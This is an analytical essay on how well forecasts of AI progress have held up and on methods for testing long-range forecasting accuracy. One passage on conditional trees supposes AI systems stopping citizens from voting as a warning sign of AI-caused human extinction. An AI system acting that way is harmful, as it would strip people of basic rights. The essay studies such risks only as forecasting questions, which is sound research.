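Later milestone forecasts may have been worse. A commenter on the forum copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that experts surveyed in 2022 put several tasks about five years away, including some that ChatGPT could do within months.

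### A scenario written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story giving his best guess about AI in each of the next five years. He did not expect every detail to come true.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about the years up to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share fully right fell from 7 of 9 claims about 2022 to 7 of 16 about 2024. These figures are rough, because the grader spent only about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition.

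Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected developers to move from just making models bigger to letting them work for longer, write notes to themselves and check one another's answers. He had also predicted that AI assistants would finally take off in 2026. Both forecasts look good. He reached them by asking what the obvious next step would be once a model could predict text well, though he says he was partly lucky to get the exact years right.

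His errors went in both directions. He expected far more AI propaganda than appeared, and thought political groups would split into separate online worlds. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse, partly because new factories took longer to build than he assumed. But he expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds two events that came earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, when he had predicted 2025.

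These reviews are not fully independent. Collier's is an interview with the forecaster, and the Astral Codex Ten post is by one of his collaborators on a later scenario, *AI 2027*. People also pay attention to the 2021 scenario largely because so much of it came true, the same selection problem that affects the records of famous futurists.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey with many participants avoids part of that problem, because the organisers collect the forecasts before anyone knows which will do well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

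| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | Too low |
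| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

The largest surprise was revenue, which was nearly twice what participants expected, even though they were more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasts would still have been too low with the correct figure, because they assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

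The participants also misjudged one of the risk questions. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but a model could also reach the "high" level by giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

Unlike this group, other forecasters guessed too high. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. According to *How did Leopold do*, the best figure was $60 billion shortly before April 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The highest score it found by then was 37.2%.

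*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts over an even shorter period. They concern a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time. Task length is based on how long a skilled person takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, METR had reported most of the progress that all three groups expected over eight months.

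### Where timelines stand now

AI researchers now give much earlier dates in surveys than they used to. AI Impacts, which ran the 2016 survey, has since repeated it three times. The latest results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the four dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

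| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between the first and last surveys, the expected wait shrank by 27 years. Eight of those years had simply passed, and the other 19 reflect a change in the forecasts. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. (The 2061 figure pools the researchers' full answers, while the 2056 date in the earlier table is a plain median of one set.)

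Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

Other current forecasts range from 2028 to the end of the century, but they concern different events:

| Who forecast, and when | Event | Median date |
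|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey | HLMI | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system, which must also assemble a complex model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
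| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the same survey's date of 2042 for HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so full automation should not come later, but the researchers put it 56 years later. The 2016 survey had a similar inconsistency, and the organisers still don't know why the gap is so large.

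The expert panel's median date of 2050 for AGI also makes it sound closer than the panel's forecasts imply. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI here as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some time before 2100, most panellists would agree that such AI exists. The 2050 date applies only if that happens. Together, the two medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the overall chance would reach 50% at a later date.

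The institute's reliance on panellists' future opinions can also mislead readers. A correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, explains that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that events by 2030 had most closely matched the "rapid" scenario for AI progress. This widely read figure did not mean that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by then.

Some revisions have moved the expected date later. Surveys before 2016 put a 50% chance of something like HLMI between 2035 and 2050, while answers to the most comparable question in 2016 put it at 2057. AI Impacts had tightened the definition, which may explain part of the increase. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues pushed back their forecast for the full automation of coding by about three years, then brought it forward again in April 2026. A single revision is therefore weak evidence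 of which direction the next will take, and testing statistically whether revisions follow a predictable pattern requires a long series of them.

In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, reported by Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less demanding than HLMI.

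### From a benchmark error to a date

Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI benchmark scores. How far their AGI dates should move as a result depends on why the scores rose faster than expected.

Suppose someone predicted in 2021 that AI would master a benchmark in 2029 and that AGI would arrive in 2045. AI then mastered the benchmark in 2025, in half the expected time.

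| Explanation for the early result | Revised date for AGI |
|---|---|
| All progress towards AGI is twice as fast as expected | 2033 |
| Progress was faster up to the benchmark, but the remaining 16 years of work will take as long as expected | 2041 |
| The benchmark required less general ability than expected | 2045 |

The benchmark error is the same in each row, but the revised dates differ by up to 12 years. The last explanation could apply to RE-Bench, for example, because its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An AI could do well on RE-Bench without being able to automate research.

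Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

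AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says it would be naive to treat the participants' good benchmark forecasts as support for their early timelines. The one-year results gave almost no reason to prefer either group's dates.

The link is more direct when a forecaster calculates the date from a model. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each modelled how spending, cheaper computing and better algorithms might lead to transformative AI. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that their estimates were close for spending and the price of computing, but far too low for algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year. Faster algorithmic progress makes the forecast date earlier if everything else in the model stays the same. But the model also needs an estimate of how much computing AGI requires, and an error in that estimate could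 cancel the correction or add to it.

### How much would one arrival prove?

The arrival of AGI would let people score their timelines, but it would give them only limited evidence about who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and another gave 20%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favours the first forecaster by only 3 to 1 (60% against 20%). Someone who had thought the second forecaster four times as likely to have the better model should still lean slightly towards the second. If 2035 passes without AGI, the result favours the second forecaster by 2 to 1 (80% against 40%).

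The exact year AGI arrives can provide more evidence if the forecasters published a probability for each year. If AGI arrives in 2031, and the first forecaster gave that year 8% while the second gave it 1%, the evidence favors the first by 8 to 1. But this requires people to agree on the year, and some researchers think AGI has already arrived.

An early arrival of AGI would also provide little evidence about how well people forecast twenty years ahead. If someone gives a probability in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2046, and it arrives in 2030, the question resolves after four years and the result is evidence about forecasting four years ahead. The question tests twenty-year foresight only if AGI takes most of that time to arrive or hasn't arrived by 2046.

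The same effect can distort the early scores for a whole set of questions. Suppose a forecaster says 90% to each of 50 questions about whether some technology will arrive by 2046. By 2031, ten have arrived. Only those ten questions can be scored, and all of them resolved "yes", so the forecaster has an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If only 20 of the 50 have arrived by 2046, the final score will be 0.49, almost twice as bad as always saying 50%. Armstrong and Sotala had the opposite problem in 2012, when they could score only the predictions that had failed.

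## Can long-range accuracy be tested without waiting decades?

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2046 this year, but they can test long-range accuracy indirectly. They can ask about something that will be known before 2046, compare a forecaster with others, test forecasting on a past period whose outcome is known, check how forecasts change over time, or run a simulated world. Each method gives results sooner but relies on an assumption that could be wrong. Tests on past periods come closest to measuring long-range accuracy, though they are hard to run fairly.

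### Early questions about a later event

An early question is useful if its answer would change people's minds about a later one. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions about AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results. The later event was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, as defined in the institute's tournament.

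Interviewers spent about an hour with each of 24 people: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would change that probability a lot. They usually did the same for two later dates, which produced a branching chain of warning signs called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and used ratings that took about a minute per question to pick a small set for closer study. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then estimated how likely each early event was, and how likely extinction would be if that event happened.

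These answers are enough to score a question. Call the early event C and the later event U. The value of information is the average change that a forecaster expects from learning the answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far an updated probability *q* is from the original *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

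The VOI is zero if the answer would not change the forecaster's probability *p* of U. Dividing the VOI by its maximum, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

Both groups gave their highest rating among the 2030 questions to one about AI systems taking away people's access to basic rights and services. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the experts put the probability of extinction at 16.8% and thought a "yes" would multiply it by 1.9, which gives 31.9%. If a "yes" has a 10% chance (an invented figure), the probability of extinction after a "no" must be 15.1%, because the two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average 16.8%. The VOI is then 0.0078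 out of a possible 0.453, or 1.7% of the uncertainty. If a "yes" had only a 1% chance, the share would fall to 0.15%, because the forecaster would hardly expect to see one.

The superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% on average and thought a "yes" would multiply it by 13.4, to about 3.4%. The experts' estimate would then be about ten times the superforecasters', down from 67 times, but the gap would widen from 17 percentage points to 29.

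McCaslin and colleagues compared the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (P = 0.025). The superforecasters expected the best platform question to remove 0.28% of their uncertainty and the question about basic rights and services to remove 3.55%. One person's strong opinion contributed heavily to that average, and every question had at least one respondent who expected to learn almost nothing from it. The researchers may also have discarded good questions by relying on quick ratings. As a check, they kept one low-rated question at random, and it ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

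The method's main weakness is that the score depends entirely on forecasters' beliefs about how the two events are linked. Someone who wrongly thinks that lost voting rights foreshadow extinction will give the question a high value. When the early questions resolve in 2030, the institute could check who forecast them well and whether people change their minds as they said they would, but neither check can show that 1.9 was the right multiplier. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the early questions and say how each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. This will add forecasters but has the same limit.

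### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Organisers recruit people with strong records, split them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

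Forecasters could also win by agreeing on an answer without doing any research. If the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, three forecasters could all say zero. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if one person is known to research every question seriously and everyone expects serious research to lead to the same answer. The others then have to do the research too to match that person.

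A June 2021 experiment tested the method on ten questions, on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases, whose answers would be known by the end of the month. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third was not scored. The table gives each group's median error relative to the average and spread of the unscored group, so lower values are better.

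| Group | People | Error in best guesses | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, paying people to match the panel worked as well as paying them for accuracy. For the full range, it worked slightly worse (P = 0.03). Both groups did better than people who were not scored.

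This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, but the panel they had to match was competing for prizes based on real outcomes. On a question about 2100, the panel would have no such prize, and its members might never have had feedback on a comparable question. A test with a horizon of less than a month also can't show whether skilled forecasters are right when they agree about events decades ahead.

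In the second experiment, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 policies such as a mask mandate. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order by how many lives they would save in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. The 2020 total was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they had not ruled it out.

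Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both teams share, and it penalises anyone who avoids the error. Suppose the right probability of some event is 30% but both teams believe 10%. A forecaster who says 30% has a better expected Brier score than the others (0.21 rather than 0.25), but gets the lowest reciprocal score because their forecast is furthest from the other team's median. Karger and colleagues recognise a similar problem with private information. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language does better by ignoring it if the other team has probably missed it. They suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That works for facts that anyone might come across, but less well for an unpopular view of AI that most forecasters have heard and rejected.

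### Asking about the past

Another approach is to ask forecasters long-range questions whose answers are already known. An experimenter could describe a country as it was in 1960, leave out its name and the date, and ask how likely it was to test a nuclear weapon within 25 years. With a hundred such cases, the experimenter could calculate a Brier score in an afternoon.

But people may recognise the cases. If a forecaster with no skill recognised one case in five, answered those correctly with certainty, and gave the base rate for the rest, their AUC would be 0.68, which looks like useful discrimination. Hiding more details makes recognition less likely but also removes the particulars that helped Tetlock's proliferation specialists. Participants also know roughly how the period turned out, including how few countries built nuclear weapons.

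*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems research a question using only documents published before a set date. This stops them from looking up the answer, but the answer may still be in their training data, so the date has to come after that data ends. A model trained on text up to early 2026 can therefore be tested only at horizons of months.

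Some researchers avoid this by training new models entirely on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish writing from before 1918 and lists several others, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could in principle ask the 1999 version of ChronoGPT for forecasts 25 years ahead and score them now.

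Long-range results for two recent models are less direct. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests TypewriterLM, a model trained on text up to 1913, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The test measures surprise, or how improbable the words are according to the model. For TypewriterLM and similar models, surprise was higher for events after their training cutoffs, while for an ordinary modern model it was about equal across all periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar test of a larger model trained on text from before 1931. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, that model's surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, and the team will develop further tests of how forecasting gets worse at longer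 horizons.

Surprise depends on a sentence's wording as well as on how hard the event was to foresee, so it is not a probability forecast. A sentence about a satellite launch in 1957 may surprise a 1930 model just because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. For the same reason, the levelling off could mean either that events 60 years ahead were no harder to foresee than events 30 years ahead, or that everything after the 1960s was about equally unfamiliar to the model. A better test would include events that never happened. Researchers could pair each true sentence with a false one, for example by naming France instead of the Soviet Union, and count how often the model assigns the true version a higher probability. To test calibration, they would also have to get the model to output explicit probabilities for events.

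Later information also gets into the training text. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that talkie learned that Franklin D. Roosevelt was US president from 1933 to 1937. Leaks can happen when a book from 1925 survives only in a later edition with a new introduction, or when a library has recorded the wrong date. Some developers also use modern models to teach historical ones to answer questions, which can pass on later ideas. Even with perfect training text, the questions can reveal later information. For example, someone in 2026 who asks a 1930 model about atomic bombs has chosen a technology that turned out to matter.

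A historical model may forecast badly because of flaws in the model rather than the length of the horizon. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…*, Talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. These are only anecdotes, and a well-informed person in 1930 might also have thought another world war unlikely. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to answers, but commercial models were much better at writing their own answers.

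A good result would therefore be more informative than a bad one. If a model with no leaked information beat the base rate at 25 years, it would show that the text of the time contained useful clues about the distant future. Market prices could be another benchmark, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses them at much shorter horizons, but few markets have priced events 25 years ahead. The test would also measure only a model's accuracy, so it would not show which living forecasters to trust.

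### How forecasts should change

A forecaster's revisions can reveal mistakes before the outcome is known. If you expect to raise your forecast next month, you should raise it now, so a coherent forecaster's expected change is always zero. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that, for such a forecaster, expected movement (the sum of the squared changes in the forecast) equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

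For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty in a forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so a forecast of 20% starts with an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the answer arrives all at once, the forecast either jumps to 100% with probability 0.2, a squared change of 0.64, or drops to 0% with probability 0.8, a squared change of 0.04. The expected movement is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, which equals the uncertainty removed. If the news arrives in many small pieces, the squared changes still add up to 0.16 on average.

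Suppose a forecast goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and up to 50% again. Each change adds 0.09 to movement, for a total of 0.27, yet the forecaster is less certain than at the start. Resolving the question will add another 0.25. This pattern suggests overreaction to news, but a coherent forecaster could also produce it by bad luck. Such a forecaster can rise from 20% to 50% at most 40% of the time, fall back to 20% at most 62.5% of the time, and rise again at most 40% of the time, so the full sequence can occur on at most 10% of questions. A single occurrence is therefore weak evidence of overreaction, but 20 occurrences in 50 unrelated questions would be very hard to explain by luck.

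The opposite pattern is also suspicious. A forecaster who repeatedly becomes nearly certain after very little movement was probably too slow to state what they believed.

For AI timelines, this test should use the probability of AGI by a fixed date rather than the median date, which can drift even if the forecaster is perfectly coherent. Someone who sees a steady 5% chance of AGI each year always has a median about 13.5 years away, so the date moves back by a year every year that AGI doesn't arrive. A coherent forecaster's fixed-date probability should also seem to drift downward until AGI arrives, if there is no other news. The same forecaster gives a 64.2% chance of AGI within 20 years, and after one year without it should lower the chance of AGI by that same date to 62.3%. This small fall balances the 5% chance of a jump to 100%, but we see only the falls until AGI arrives.

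Forecasters' AI timelines have moved in both directions, and a single surprise such as ChatGPT can shift dozens of related forecasts at once, so even fifty AI questions may be too few. Failing the test also doesn't prove that someone handles evidence badly. Revisions should average zero only under the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who began with a badly mistaken view of AI could respond perfectly to each piece of news and still revise in the same direction for years.

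Passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who says 20% for every question and never changes that forecast until the answer arrives shows no unexplained movement before then, even if the events happen 60% of the time.

### Worlds that run more than once

Real history happens only once, so nobody can check whether a 30% forecast of a single event was right. Tetlock and colleagues regard history as a random process that could have turned out differently, and in a simulation researchers can count how often each outcome occurs. They could create a simulated world of competing states, let forecasters study it up to a certain year, and then run it 1,000 times from that point. If a war starts within 25 simulated years in 300 of the runs, the correct forecast was 30%, give or take about 3 percentage points due to chance.

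This method would let forecasters get feedback on hundreds of 25-year questions in a week, and let researchers compare short-range and long-range skill in the same people. Researchers could also test the other methods, for example by checking whether the teams that agree most closely under reciprocal scoring are also the most accurate, or whether the answers to highly rated early questions change the chance of the later event.

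There is some evidence that tournament skill carries over to simulations of complex social systems. Karger and colleagues mention, though only in passing, that superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated when predicting patterns of outcomes in these simulations.

The designers of a simulated world decide how often it changes course, so an accuracy curve from the simulation would mostly reflect their choices. The ranking of forecasters is more likely than the curve to carry over to the real world, provided the simulation rewards the same skills. That condition is doubtful for AGI, because a simulation can contain only the inventions its designers thought of.

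### What each method measures

| Method | Calibration | Discrimination | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trees | Only on the early questions | Only on the early questions | Yes, if people's later updates are compared with their stated ones |
| Reciprocal scoring | No | No | No, it measures agreement with other forecasters |
| Disguised historical cases | Yes, unless people recognise the cases or know the base rate | Yes, unless people recognise the cases | Only if people answer linked questions |
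| Date-limited language models | Yes, for the model, if it states probabilities | Yes, for the model, if the test includes events that didn't happen | Only if the model answers linked questions |
| Revision test | No, though steady drift can be a warning sign | No | Yes |
| Simulated worlds | Yes, within the simulation | Yes, within the simulation | Yes, if forecasters revise as the world runs |
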